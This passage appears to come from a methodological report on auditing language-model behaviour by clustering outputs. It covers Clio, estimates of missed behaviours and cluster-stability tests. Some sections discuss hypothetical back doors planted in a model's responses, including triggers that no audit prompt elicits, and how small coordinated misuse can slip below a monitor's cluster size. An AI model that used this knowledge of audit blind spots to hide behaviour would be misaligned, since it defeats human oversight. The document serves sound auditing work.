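| Voice commands, by intent | 60 | 64 (0.55) | 57 (0.70) |
| Voice commands, by domain | 18 | 20 (0.62) | 16 (0.59) |
| Reddit comments, by emotion | 27 | 25 (0.08) | 22 (0.08) |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 22 (0.58) | 18 (0.53) |
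| Forum titles, by site | 121 | 117 (0.46) | 35 (0.18) |

The range improved the average index by 0.10, but all of that gain came from the assistant queries and the forum titles. The gain on the assistant queries may be partly luck. Over three runs with a range, the index there averaged 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.23, and it varied mostly with whether the agents built clusters out of queries that belonged to no category. The forum titles are a clearer case, because the labels divided them into 121 groups while the system, without a range, found 35 broad subjects. Those 35 subjects may well be a sensible way to divide forum titles.

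The voice commands show the same thing more directly, because the two rows contain the same 2,974 commands. One set of labels divides them into 60 intents and the other into 18 domains, and both are reasonable. Without a range, the system still returned 57 clusters for the intents and 16 for the domains. The texts were identical, so the user's sentence about the purpose presumably caused most of the difference. When Löwe and Silcock removed that sentence in another test but kept the range, the average index fell by only 0.05. They never removed both, so the results don't show that the agents can find the right level of detail from the texts alone.

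An auditor can't choose a range the way Löwe and Silcock did, because they took theirs from the labels, which an auditor doesn't have. If the auditor asks for 5 to 8 behaviours, the synthesizer will try to return 5 to 8, so getting that many isn't evidence that the range was right. Other settings also affect the number. With six or seven proposers, the cluster counts differed from the labelled counts by a total of 21 across the seven collections, compared with 58 with eight or nine proposers, although each figure comes from a single run.

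The agents can also merge real groups because the texts don't show the difference. For the forum titles, the first list had separate clusters for programmers working on three blockchains, Ethereum, EOSIO and Tezos. The auditor found few texts for the last two, and the investigator recommended merging all three. EOSIO and Tezos were separate forums, with 19 and 15 of the 4,156 titles, but fewer than half of those titles named the blockchain. The same could happen to the poor programs in the password audit. An agent reading the code might recognise a few with low confidence, conclude that the cluster was too small, and merge the rest into "supplies a program".

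### Clio

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) shows how the aim of exploring millions of conversations affects the choice of k, the number of clusters. Anthropic built the system to study how people use its Claude models without having staff read the raw conversations. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted. Clio embeds the answers and groups them with k-means, and another model names each cluster after reading 50 answers from inside it and 50 from just outside. Most of the published results concern what users asked for, but an auditor could ask about the audited model's behaviour instead.

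Tamkin and colleagues set the number of clusters, k, according to the number of conversations. Their k was often in the thousands, and they do not claim it is the true number of clusters. They found that k-means worked surprisingly well at picking out neighbourhoods in what they call a "continuous manifold of conversation types", meaning that one type shades into the next.

Tying k to the size of the dataset helps readers browse, because it can keep each cluster small enough to describe. But k then does not measure how many behaviours the model has. If an auditor doubles the number of responses and keeps the average cluster size the same, the number of "behaviours" also doubles, even though the model has not changed.

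Anthropic kept its exact values secret because they would help someone work out how much coordinated activity could escape notice. The cost estimate for Clio assumes 100,000 conversations in 1,000 clusters, or 100 per cluster on average. At that size, a spam campaign of 20 conversations would probably be grouped into a neighbouring cluster, while one of several hundred might well get its own. The number of clusters therefore partly determines the smallest pattern that staff are likely to see. To protect privacy, Clio also drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, which removes some rare behaviours. Anthropic does not apply this rule when it uses Clio to look for misuse.

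Fine clusters have been useful there. Staff found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on one topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the pattern revealed a coordinated operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Staff also compared how often automatic safety filters flagged each cluster with how concerning a language model judged it to be. This showed that the filters were flagging harmless conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Staff would probably have missed those errors if they had only seen the average for a cluster as broad as "games".

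### What the 94% score measured

Clio's best-known test score, 94%, is the share of test conversations that ended up in the right broad category. Tamkin and colleagues chose 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude invent narrower topics within each and write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio grouped these into fine clusters without seeing the categories. The researchers then gave it the 20 category names, and Claude assigned each fine cluster to the one that fitted best. Random guessing would have scored 5%. On a second set of conversations, about harmful subjects, Clio scored 84%.

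The score is weak evidence that Clio had the right number of fine clusters, because it can detect too few but hardly ever too many. Suppose 1,000 conversations concern financial planning. Whether Clio divides them into 5 clusters, 50, or even 1,000 clusters of one conversation each, the score is perfect as long as Claude assigns every cluster to financial planning. The score would clearly fall only if k were so small that clusters mixed different categories.

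In a manual check, reviewers read 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters and found that about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster did not clearly belong there. Titles were accurate for 99% of the clusters from ordinary conversations and 96% of those from conversations that safety systems had flagged. This is good evidence that readers can trust the titles, but two clusters with accurate titles can still describe the same thing. Tamkin and colleagues warn that several Clio clusters may cover one behaviour, in which case a count of clusters would include that behaviour more than once.

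### Reporting several levels at once

An auditor can publish a hierarchy of clusters instead of relying on a single k. For the password audit, the top level would show that the model refused 30% of requests and supplied a program for 70%. The second level would divide the programs into sound ones (60% of all responses) and poor ones (10%), and could divide the refusals by tone. A manager could read just the top level, and an engineer could read both.

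Clio builds its hierarchy from the bottom up. It embeds the names and descriptions of the fine clusters and groups the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude then removes duplicates across neighbourhoods, assigns every fine cluster to one broader category and renames the categories to fit their contents. Clio repeats this until it reaches the desired number of top-level categories.

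The analyst still chooses the number of fine clusters, top categories and levels. Clio shrinks the count by the same factor at each level, so 1,000 fine clusters and 10 top categories in three levels imply a middle level of about 100. Claude may propose between half and one and a half times the target number. Claude's instructions also call for specific names and a slight preference for categories that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This preference suits a safety team but could make harm look more prominent than in a neutral summary.

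Broad categories can be easy to read but uninformative. In Anthropic's examples from WildChat, a request for concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real" and a question about reducing GPU load while fine-tuning a language model both fall under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". Claude must also choose one parent for each cluster even when several would fit, so the prevalence of a top category depends on many close decisions. A hierarchy works best when the auditor reports the prevalence at each level and says which level supports each finding.

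### Comparing computer topics with human themes

An auditor could also ask people to categorise the material, then choose the settings that best reproduce their categories. University of Missouri researchers made such a comparison in the *International Journal of Qualitative Methods*, using 32 interviews in which nursing teachers, practitioners and students discussed generative AI. Emarat Al Youm's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستمع لكلامنا لكنه لا يفهم ماذا نقصد* (2026) reports that they compared 12 themes already identified by human researchers with topics from BERTopic, a program that normally combines embeddings, UMAP and HDBSCAN. For 11 of the 12 themes, at least one BERTopic topic was sufficiently similar.

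This apparently strong agreement comes from a measure that, like Clio's test, is lenient about granularity. A theme counts as found if any topic resembles it, so splitting one theme into five topics need not lower the score. BERTopic split some themes into smaller topics, which made the main message harder to interpret, and elsewhere it combined several distinct ideas into one broad topic. Changing k alone would not fix both faults, because fewer clusters would tend to worsen the merging and more would tend to worsen the splitting. The researchers also found little evidence that the program regularly produced meaningful insights the human analysts had missed, which an auditor looking for unlisted behaviours would most want from it.

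The team turned its comparison into a six-stage procedure called AURA (Alignment and Usefulness Rating Audit), which judges whether computer-generated topics fit the material and are useful. In *New Mizzou research seeks to streamline focus group data using artificial intelligence* (2026), Chau Tong, one of the researchers, told KBIA that "you have to have the human truth" to know whether the results are good. People can feasibly read 32 interviews, but with thousands of responses they can read only a sample, and their themes will reflect how finely they chose to divide it. Two careful readers of the password audit could find three themes and five, so the judgement of the software would depend on which reader the auditor had hired.

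## How many behaviours the sample has missed

Neither reader of the password audit can report a behaviour that doesn't occur in its 300 responses, however finely they divide them. The number of clusters can therefore be lower than the number of behaviours the model has. It can also be higher if the software has split one behaviour into several clusters. Statisticians have methods for estimating how many behaviours a sample has missed, most of them developed for counting animal species, but false splits can badly distort the estimates.

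### The chance of missing a rare behaviour

Suppose the model also hides a back door in 1% of its responses. If the responses are independent, the chance that a behaviour with rate p never appears in n of them is (1 − p)^n. For a sample of 300, the chance of seeing no back door is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Conversely, an auditor who has seen no back door in 300 independent responses can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

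If the software needs ten examples to form a cluster, one is not enough. The 300 responses would contain three back doors on average, and the chance of ten or more is about one in a thousand. The auditor would need about 1,570 responses for a 95% chance of at least ten.

| Rate of the behaviour | Chance of missing it in 300 responses | Responses for a 95% chance of one example | Responses for a 95% chance of ten |
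|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost none | 29 | about 155 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 | about 1,570 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 2,995 | about 15,700 |

Lowering the minimum cluster size can reveal rarer behaviours, but two or three similar responses may be a coincidence. Hodoscope has no minimum size, though very rare behaviour may still not form a visible concentration.

Seeing every rare behaviour is also harder than seeing any particular one. If a model had 20 behaviours that each appeared in 1% of responses, an audit of 300 responses would miss about one of them on average, and about 63% of such audits would miss at least one.

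### Why many responses to a few prompts count for less

These figures assume independent responses, but responses to the same prompt tend to be alike. Suppose 1% of prompts trigger the back door every time and the rest never do. An auditor who sends 300 different prompts still has a 5% chance of missing it. One who sends 15 different prompts 20 times each also collects 300 responses, but has an 86% chance (0.99^15) of missing it.

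Most behaviours probably fall between these extremes. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar responses to the same prompt are. It is 0 if they are no more similar than responses to different prompts, and 1 if they are identical. With m responses per prompt, the usual correction divides the number of responses by the "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 responses to each of 120 prompts and found a ρ of 0.258. The design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 responses were worth about 407 independent ones. More responses per prompt would have added little, because the responses to one prompt can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, or about four here. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found an even lower limit when models repeatedly rated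 the same item. Ten ratings on one test were worth between one and two independent ratings.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that putting the corrected number into a formula for independent responses gives only a rough answer, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the rate vary from prompt to prompt. With 15 prompts, 20 responses to each and a ρ of 0.258, the chance of missing a 1% behaviour is 60% by the rough method and 38% by the beta-binomial model, both far above 5%.

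The same paper examines a published safety evaluation that sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged four prompts. These counts put the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence. They don't give the rate per response, which matters more to users, because the evaluation didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad.

Auditors usually do better to spend their budget on more varied prompts, and rewording a few templates may not add enough variety. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared tests of 100 mathematics problems. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 when they were 10 variants of each of 10 templates.

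### Good-Turing coverage

An auditor can't use the formula (1 − p)^n for a behaviour nobody has seen, because its rate, p, is unknown. A method I. J. Good published in 1953 avoids this problem by estimating the "missing mass", the probability that the next response will show a behaviour not yet in the sample. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces the method to Good's wartime code-breaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

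A response taken out of the sample would show a behaviour missing from the rest only if it is a singleton, meaning the only member of its cluster. The share of responses that are singletons therefore estimates the missing mass. Coverage is 1 minus that share.

Suppose a model answers one question 20 times, and the answers form clusters of 9, 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The auditor has seen seven types of answer, four of them singletons. The missing mass is 4/20, or 0.2, and the coverage is 0.8. About one in five further answers should be of a new type.

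With 20 answers, this is a rough estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that for n independent answers, the error is at most 1/n + 2.42√(ln 80 / n) with 95% confidence. This bound is 0.30 for 300 answers, but for 20 it is more than 1, which guarantees nothing. Actual errors are usually much smaller than the bound.

### From coverage to a number of behaviours

Coverage measures how much of the model's output the sample represents, so it doesn't show how many types are missing. The other 20% could consist of a few types or hundreds of very rare ones. The simplest estimate of the total number of types is the number seen divided by the coverage, which gives 7/0.8 = 8.75. This assumes that 80% of the output contains 80% of the types, but unseen types tend to be rarer than seen ones, so the true number is probably higher.

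The Chao1 estimator, which Anne Chao introduced in 1984, also uses the number of pairs (clusters with exactly two members). If every rare type appears λ times on average, the numbers of types seen zero times, once and twice should be roughly in the proportion 1 : λ : λ²/2. With f₁ singletons and f₂ pairs, the number never seen is then f₁²/(2f₂). If some types are rarer than others, the number never seen is larger. Chiu and Chao (2016) therefore describe Chao1 as a lower bound in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*.

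A bias-corrected version also works when there are no pairs. With k types seen, it is

k + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)) = 7 + (4 × 3)/(2 × 2) = 10

The uncorrected formula gives 15 for the same answers, so with a sample this small the choice of formula matters a great deal.

The lower bound can also be far below the true number. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (Ma and Yang, 2025) reproduces a naturalist's butterfly records from the early 1940s, with 118 species seen once, 74 seen twice and 304 never seen. The corrected Chao1 estimator, which uses the numbers of species seen once and twice, gives only about 92 unseen species.

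In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) asked a language model 15 times which oil producer is a close American ally. The answers formed six clusters, including three singletons and two pairs. They then assumed that 21 further answers were possible, each with a probability of 1%. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass was 0.20, close to the assumed 0.21, but Chao's formula gave 2.25 unseen answers instead of 21. An auditor can therefore trust an estimate of coverage more than an estimate of the total number of behaviours.

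An auditor can also forecast how many new types a few more answers will bring, then collect those answers and check the forecast. The Good-Toulmin formula for this is f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ and so on, where t is the number of new answers divided by the number of old ones. In the 20-answer example, it predicts about 0.94 new types from five more answers. The formula becomes unstable if the new sample is larger than the old one.

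### How false splits inflate the estimates

All these estimates rely on singletons, and a judge creates a false singleton whenever it fails to recognise a paraphrase. The table shows the effect of grouping the 20 answers differently.

| Grouping | Types seen | Coverage | Coverage-adjusted estimate | Chao1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 5, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 0.8 | 8.75 | 10 |
| two answers split from the largest cluster | 9 | 0.7 | 12.9 | 16.5 |
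| two singletons merged into a pair | 6 | 0.9 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| all four singletons moved to the largest cluster | 3 | 1.0 | 3 | 3 |

Two false splits raise the cluster count by two but the Chao1 estimate by 6.5. If all four singletons were paraphrases of the most common answer, there would be only three types and no sign that any were missing.

Biologists who count species from DNA have the same problem. According to Chiu and Chao, sequencing errors can produce so many false singletons that singletons make up more than 60% of the species in a sample. Chiu and Chao discard the observed number of singletons and estimate the true number from how many species were seen two, three and four times. This might help in a large audit if the judge's errors mostly produce clusters of one response. If the judge also splits wordy refusals into clusters of two or three, the counts behind the estimate will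 be wrong too.

Software that removes singletons causes the opposite error. *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics* warns that one common DNA-processing tool deletes them and another keeps them, so the estimated number of species depends on the tool. Similarly, if an auditor ignores the responses that HDBSCAN labels as noise, no singletons remain and the estimated coverage is always 100%.

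Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, show how much the estimated total depends on granularity. For each of five tasks, they collected 180 short instructions meant to improve a model's performance and grouped them by shared words. Under a strict rule for matching instructions, nearly every one was new, and the supply looked endless. Under a looser rule, the same instructions gave finite Chao1 estimates, such as 191 for one task and 550 for another. The estimates were also unstable. For a third task the estimate was 337, but it ranged from 159 to 498 depending on which of the three collection runs was left out.

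### Semantic entropy from ten answers

Semantic entropy measures how widely answers spread over different meanings. Small samples underestimate it because they miss some meanings and overstate the shares of the rest. If a model has ten equally likely answers, each with a different meaning, the true entropy is ln 10, or 2.30. Ten samples would contain about 6.5 of those answers on average, so the average estimate can't exceed 1.87.

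Missed behaviours matter in audits that look for suspicious uniformity. The audit by Min and colleagues required all six responses to a prompt to share a cluster. A model that gives a different answer 10% of the time would still pass that part of the test 53% of the time.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* tries to correct the entropy by first estimating the "alphabet size", the number of meanings the model could express in answer to a question. It combines two estimates. One is the number of types seen divided by Good-Turing coverage, which is undefined if every answer is a singleton. The other treats the answers as a network, with links weighted by how strongly the answers entail each other. The network estimate equals the number of groups of answers if the groups are completely separate, and can be a fraction if they partly overlap. The "hybrid" method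 takes the larger of the two estimates, or the network estimate alone if every answer is a singleton.

The method then corrects the entropy in three steps:

1. Multiply each observed share by the number of types seen, divided by the estimated alphabet size. This leaves room for unseen meanings.
2. Calculate −p ln p for each reduced share p.
3. Divide each result by 1 − (1 − p)^n, the chance that a meaning with that share would appear in the sample at all. This gives rare meanings extra weight, to stand in for similar ones that the sample missed.

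For the 20 answers above, an alphabet size of 8.75 raises the entropy from 1.54 to 1.87.

The researchers tested the correction on five models and four sets of questions. The true entropy is unknown, so they used a reference value calculated from 100 answers and the model's own probabilities for them. With only ten answers, the hybrid method came closer to the reference value than the two alternatives in all 20 combinations of model and question set. For Mistral on biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 2.04 to 0.73. The correction can also overshoot. On three questions, a very rare second meaning appeared early, and the corrected entropy was about ten times the reference value.

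To check the software's groupings, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini answer each of 131 questions 100 times, and one person sorted the answers by meaning. When all the answers to a question meant the same thing, any pair the software separated was a false split.

| Grouping method | Pairs judged as the person did, several meanings | Pairs falsely split, one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| entailment, small classifier | 85% | 11% |
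| entailment, language model | 84% | 20% |
| embeddings, DBSCAN with cut-off 0.05 | 82% | 23% |
| embeddings, HDBSCAN | 69% | 40% |

Even the best method separated about one in nine pairs that belonged together. The researchers took the clusters as given when they tested their estimators, and they acknowledge that false splits can make the final entropy too high.

They also ranked 11 methods by how well each distinguished wrong answers from right ones, giving each a range of plausible ranks. The network estimate ranked between 1st and 3rd, hybrid alphabet size between 1st and 4th, and corrected entropy 4th or 5th. Standard semantic entropy, the plain number of clusters, and the alphabet size from Good-Turing alone all ranked between 7th and 11th. The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from measuring partial similarity, not from the species-counting formula.

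In a follow-up, *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) replaced the Good-Turing estimate of missing mass with one that doesn't depend directly on singletons. In simulations with ten samples and more than ten possible types, their method had the lowest average error for all eight families of distributions they tried. On real answers from language models, it was almost indistinguishable from several older corrections.

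### Fitting all the cluster sizes at once

Ma and Yang propose a more flexible alternative that uses the sizes of all the clusters instead of giving singletons a special role. A type with rate r should appear about nr times in n responses, with predictable random variation. The software uses this to look for the mixture of common and rare types that makes the observed cluster sizes most likely. This is called nonparametric maximum likelihood because the auditor does not have to assume a particular shape for the mixture. The auditor can then use the mixture to calculate the entropy or the number of unseen types.

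The basic method requires the total number of types, including unseen ones. When that total is unknown, another version adds hypothetical types with a count of zero until adding more no longer improves the fit. In simulations with 500 types, this version's estimate of the total approached 500 as the sample grew, whether or not the types were equally likely.

Ma and Yang also tested the basic method on four language models and three question sets, using ten answers to each of 200 questions per combination. They measured how well the estimated entropy detected questions that a model answered inconsistently. It beat standard semantic entropy in 9 of the 12 combinations, but by at most 0.014 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They fixed the total at 25 meanings per question, so the test doesn't show that the method can find the number of behaviours from ten answers. The method also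 takes the clusters as given, so false splits would distort its estimates too.

### Behaviours that the prompts never bring out

All these methods estimate what further responses to the same kind of prompt would show. If a model hides a back door only when a request mentions a particular company, and no prompt does, the rate of that behaviour in the audit is zero and no number of responses will reveal it. The behaviour also produces no singletons, so the coverage could be close to 100% even though the audit has missed the model's most dangerous behaviour.

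The estimate also depends on how the auditor obtains the sample. Spangher and colleagues estimated that there were 337 kinds of instruction when a small model proposed them, and 1,061 when a more advanced model did so for the same task. Even an accurate estimate from the first sample would not have counted instructions that only the second model could produce. An auditor who reports 95% coverage should therefore state which prompts, model settings and grouping rule the figure applies to.

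## Whether the clusters recur in new samples and with other prompts

An auditor who states the prompts, model settings and grouping rule behind a result still needs to know how much the result depends on them. If a slightly different audit would have produced other clusters, readers have little reason to treat the reported ones as behaviours of the model. Clusters are stable if they return when the auditor changes something that shouldn't matter, and each possible change tests for a different weakness.

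| What the auditor changes | What it may mean if the clusters change too |
|---|---|
| random seed | several groupings of the same data are about equally good |
| responses drawn for the same prompts | the sample is too small, or a boundary runs through a crowded region |
| prompts | the clusters depend on what the auditor asked |
| wording of each prompt | the model reacts to phrasing |
| embedding model | the groups exist in only one representation |
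| language model that groups or names | the groups depend on one model's judgement |

Changing the random seed is the easiest test to run, but it is also the least strict because the data stay the same. Yao and colleagues got consistent results across ten seeds on exam questions, even though those questions may not form separate groups.

Rerunning the clustering with a new seed, embedding model or judge gives the same responses a second set of cluster labels, which the auditor can compare directly with the first. New responses have no earlier labels to compare. *Clustering Stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes two ways to give them labels from the old clustering. The auditor can assign each new response to the nearest old cluster centre, or train a classifier on the old clusters and use it to label the new responses, though the classifier may add its own bias.

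### Agreement between two groupings

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) starts from the plain Rand index (RI), which is the share of pairs of items that two groupings treat the same way, either by putting both items in one cluster or by keeping them apart. The ARI then corrects for chance:

ARI = (RI − expected RI) / (maximum RI − expected RI)

Suppose one run divides six responses into {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, and another divides them into {a, b} and {c, d, e, f}. Six responses make 15 pairs.

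| | Together in second run | Apart in second run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together in first run | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Apart in first run | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 7 | 8 | 15 |

The runs agree on 4 + 6 = 10 pairs, so the RI is 10/15. If the clusters kept their sizes but had random members, the runs would agree on (6 × 7)/15 + (9 × 8)/15 = 7.6 pairs on average. The maximum is 15, so the ARI is (10 − 7.6)/(15 − 7.6) = 0.324. Only one response moved, but one move lowers the index a lot in a set this small.

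In a larger set, the ARI can stay high even when a small cluster disappears. Suppose one run of the password audit separates the 180 sound programs, the 30 poor ones and the 90 refusals, and another run merges the poor programs with the sound ones. The ARI between the two runs is 0.76, well above the 0.60 that Dong and colleagues required, even though the second run has lost the cluster of poor programs, which is the most important one.

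### A score for each cluster

A method by Hennig avoids this problem by scoring every cluster separately. It uses the Jaccard similarity of two clusters, which is the number of items in both divided by the number in either. R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling* describes the procedure:

1. Cluster all the responses.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample, which is a random sample of the same size drawn with replacement. It contains about 63% of the different responses, some of them more than once.
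3. Cluster the sample in the same way.
4. Take the members of each original cluster that are in the sample, and find the new cluster with the highest Jaccard similarity to them.
5. Repeat about 100 times and average the similarities for each original cluster.

When the poor programs merge with the sound ones, they score 30/210, or 0.14. The sound programs score 0.86 and the refusals 1, so it is clear which cluster failed. The manual offers these guidelines for the average:

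| Average Jaccard | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | highly stable |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | stable |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | there may be a pattern, but its exact members are very doubtful |
| below 0.6 | do not trust the cluster |

An auditor can calculate these scores for each k and choose the largest k at which every cluster reaches 0.75, or keep one k and report only the clusters that pass. The second option may suit an audit better because the auditor can still report the other clusters when one fails.

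Bootstrapping can make small clusters look less stable than they are. By default, the software drops repeated responses from each bootstrap sample, so a cluster of 30 responses keeps about 19. HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 25 would then miss the cluster in nearly every sample, however distinct it was. An auditor should lower the minimum size in proportion to the reduced sample.

### Prediction strength

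*Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength* (Tibshirani and Walther, 2005) treats clustering as a classification problem. If the groups are real, clusters found in one half of the data should predict which items belong together in the other half.

1. Split the responses at random into a training half and a test half, and cluster each half into k clusters.
2. Assign every test response to the nearest training centre.
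3. For each test cluster, calculate the share of its pairs that the training centres also put together.
4. Take the lowest share as the prediction strength for that k, and average it over many random splits.

Tibshirani and Walther recommend the largest number of clusters, k, with a prediction strength above 0.8 or 0.9, according to R Documentation's *Prediction strength for estimating number of clusters*. A single cluster always scores 1, so the result is k = 1 if no larger k exceeds the cutoff.

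Taking the lowest share makes this a strict test for small clusters. In the password audit, a test half might contain 15 poor programs, which form 105 pairs. If the training centres assigned two of the 15 to the sound programs, 79 pairs would stay together, for a score of 0.75. The auditor would then reject k = 3 and report only two clusters, programs and refusals, even if all the other responses were in the right place. Hennig and Lin found, however, that the threshold is easy to reach at k = 2 even without real groups.

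### Consensus clustering

Consensus clustering combines the results of many runs instead of comparing runs two at a time. The software clusters many random subsamples of the responses. For each pair of responses, it then calculates the share of runs that put them in the same cluster, counting only runs that included both. If the clusters are perfectly stable, every share is 0 or 1.

To choose k, the analyst repeats the process for each candidate, counts the ambiguous pairs (for instance, those with shares between 0.1 and 0.9), and picks the k with the fewest. If the two groupings of six responses above each came up in half the runs, 5 of the 15 pairs would have a share of 0.5 and count as ambiguous. All five involve response c, so an auditor could read c and decide by hand where it belongs. A single agreement score would not have shown which response to read.

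Consensus clustering can make data with no groups look stable, and other resampling methods have the same weakness. Von Luxburg notes that instability tends to rise with k even in data without clusters, so choosing the most stable k favours small values of k. Analysts can correct for this by dividing the instability at each k by the instability of artificial data without groups, or of randomly shuffled labels. They must also decide how much to change the data. A very small subsample may destroy the groups, while a tiny change makes any grouping look stable.

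### Repeated runs on language models

*Diverse by Reasoning* (Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues, 2026) grouped 25 language models by how they reason, so that a few representatives could vote on forecasts in place of all 25. Every model answered the same 350 questions from seven tests. The researchers embedded each model's written reasoning, averaged its 350 embeddings into one point, and grouped the points with k-means.

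The silhouette score was higher with two clusters (0.334) than with three (0.237), but Chetlapalli and colleagues chose three because two representatives often disagree with no way to break the tie. On one forecasting test, ties affected 72 of 100 questions with two clusters and 32 with three. To test stability, they drew 350 questions with replacement, recalculated the models' averages and clustered the models again, repeating this 500 times. With three clusters, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.767, which they describe as reasonably stable.

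That figure only just passes Hennig's guideline of 0.75, and it is an average over three clusters, whereas the guideline applies to each cluster separately. The clusters had 12, 8 and 5 members. If two models moved from the smallest cluster to the middle one, the average would still be 0.80, but the smallest cluster would score only 0.60. The clusters also depend on the method. Hierarchical clustering with k = 3 put one model, Grok 4.3, in a cluster of its own. Chetlapalli and colleagues say they don't regard the clusters as intrinsic types of model, and the evidence supports that caution.

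In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026) clustered a model's internal activity instead of its text. Each data point was the activity in one layer of Phi-4 as the model processed one token of a solution to a problem like finding the shortest route through a set of cities. With k = 50, some clusters seemed to match steps in the reasoning, such as looking for the nearest city.

The researchers recorded what share of each response's tokens fell into each cluster, and used these shares to measure how much any two responses differed. They did this with 5, 30, 50 and 100 clusters. The differences measured with 50 and 100 clusters had a correlation above 0.98. This is good evidence that comparisons between responses don't depend on choosing 50 clusters over 100, but it isn't evidence that the model has 50 kinds of reasoning step.

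Lippl and colleagues also formed clusters from 1 to 50 responses, and found high ARI scores once they used at least five. Five responses may not be enough in an ordinary audit, where each response usually supplies only one data point, because each response in this study supplied one for every token.

The researchers also tested whether the clusters correspond to anything the model does. They derived a direction from the activity linked to each cluster and added it to the model's activity while the model worked on a problem. The direction for giving a final answer cut the number of tokens before the answer by 82% at the best layer and strength, and by 61% at a fixed setting. The nearest-city direction increased the share of routes built that way by 56% at its best setting, but by only 0.7% at the fixed one. For the final-answer cluster, this is stronger evidence than stability could give.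 An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can't run this test.

Grouping by a language model seems to be much less repeatable. *AgentGrad* (Chu, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves the prompts of teams of AI agents. After a failure, a language model writes a note on how one agent's prompt should change. A language model then groups similar notes and decides how many groups to make. Chu and colleagues ran the grouping five times on the same notes. The ARI between runs was 0.515 for notes from HotpotQA, a question-answering test, and 0.412 for notes from PUPA, a privacy test.

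Chu and colleagues conclude that the model finds recurring structure, since both values are well above chance. That is fair, but the notes were the same each time, so the disagreement came from the grouping alone. An auditor who also collected new responses should expect less agreement. The sets of notes were probably small, as the original prompts failed only 76 HotpotQA tasks and 31 PUPA tasks in training. Moving a few notes between clusters could therefore have lowered the index considerably.

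The system's final performance depended much less on the groups. When Chu and colleagues grouped the notes by embedding instead, scores on five tests fell by 0.1 to 1.2 points. On PUPA, even random groups lowered the score by only 0.3 points. The system tries out each revised prompt before accepting it, which limits the harm from a bad group. An audit that reports the list of clusters as its result has no such safeguard.

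### A wrong number can be stable

In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006), Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál argued that stability is a poor tool for choosing k. Their proof covers methods that minimise an objective function, as k-means does with squared distance. For these methods, stability in large samples depends on whether a single grouping has the lowest value, regardless of how many real groups there are. In a large enough sample, each grouping's value is close to its value over everything the model could produce, so if one grouping has the lowest value, every large sample will lead to nearly the same clusters. If two groupings tie because the data are symmetric, chance differences between samples will determine which one the method selects, and the clusters will change.

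| Data | Real groups | k | Result in large samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| values spread evenly from 0 to 1 | none | any number | stable |
| three groups, two of them close together | 3 | 2 | stable |
| one large group and one small group | 2 | 3 | stable |
| equal amounts spread over 0–4 and 12–16 | 2 | 3 | unstable |
| the same, with slightly more in one interval | 2 | 3 | stable |

The case of evenly spread values matters most for audits. If flattery varied smoothly from none to extreme, k-means would cut it into the same three slices in every large sample with k = 3, and the same seven with k = 7, so an auditor could report either number as stable. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) illustrates another case, in which there are three groups and k-means with k = 2 always joins the two that are close together.

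With two equal intervals and k = 3, k-means has to split one of them, and the best centres are either 2, 13 and 15 or 1, 3 and 14. If 51% of the data lie in one interval, splitting that interval becomes slightly better. In a sample of 300, k-means would still split the other interval about 40% of the time, so the clusters would look unstable. In a sample of 100,000, it would almost never split the other interval. Collecting more responses can therefore make the wrong number of clusters look more stable.

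High stability may mean little in practice. *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery*, which used students' activity records, reports an average ARI of 0.984 when the researchers clustered random subsamples of 80% of the students. Yet about 65% of the students were in one cluster close to the overall average, and HDBSCAN had found no clusters. The five clusters were almost perfectly repeatable, but this doesn't show that there were five kinds of student.

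### A right number can be unstable

The same theory implies that clusters can fail to recur even when their number is right. Suppose many responses repeat a stock answer, and the others differ from it by the same amount in every direction, so that the points form a tight core inside a ring. These are two distinct groups, but k-means with k = 2 can only divide the points with a straight line. Rotating the line doesn't change the k-means objective, so each sample may produce a different split.

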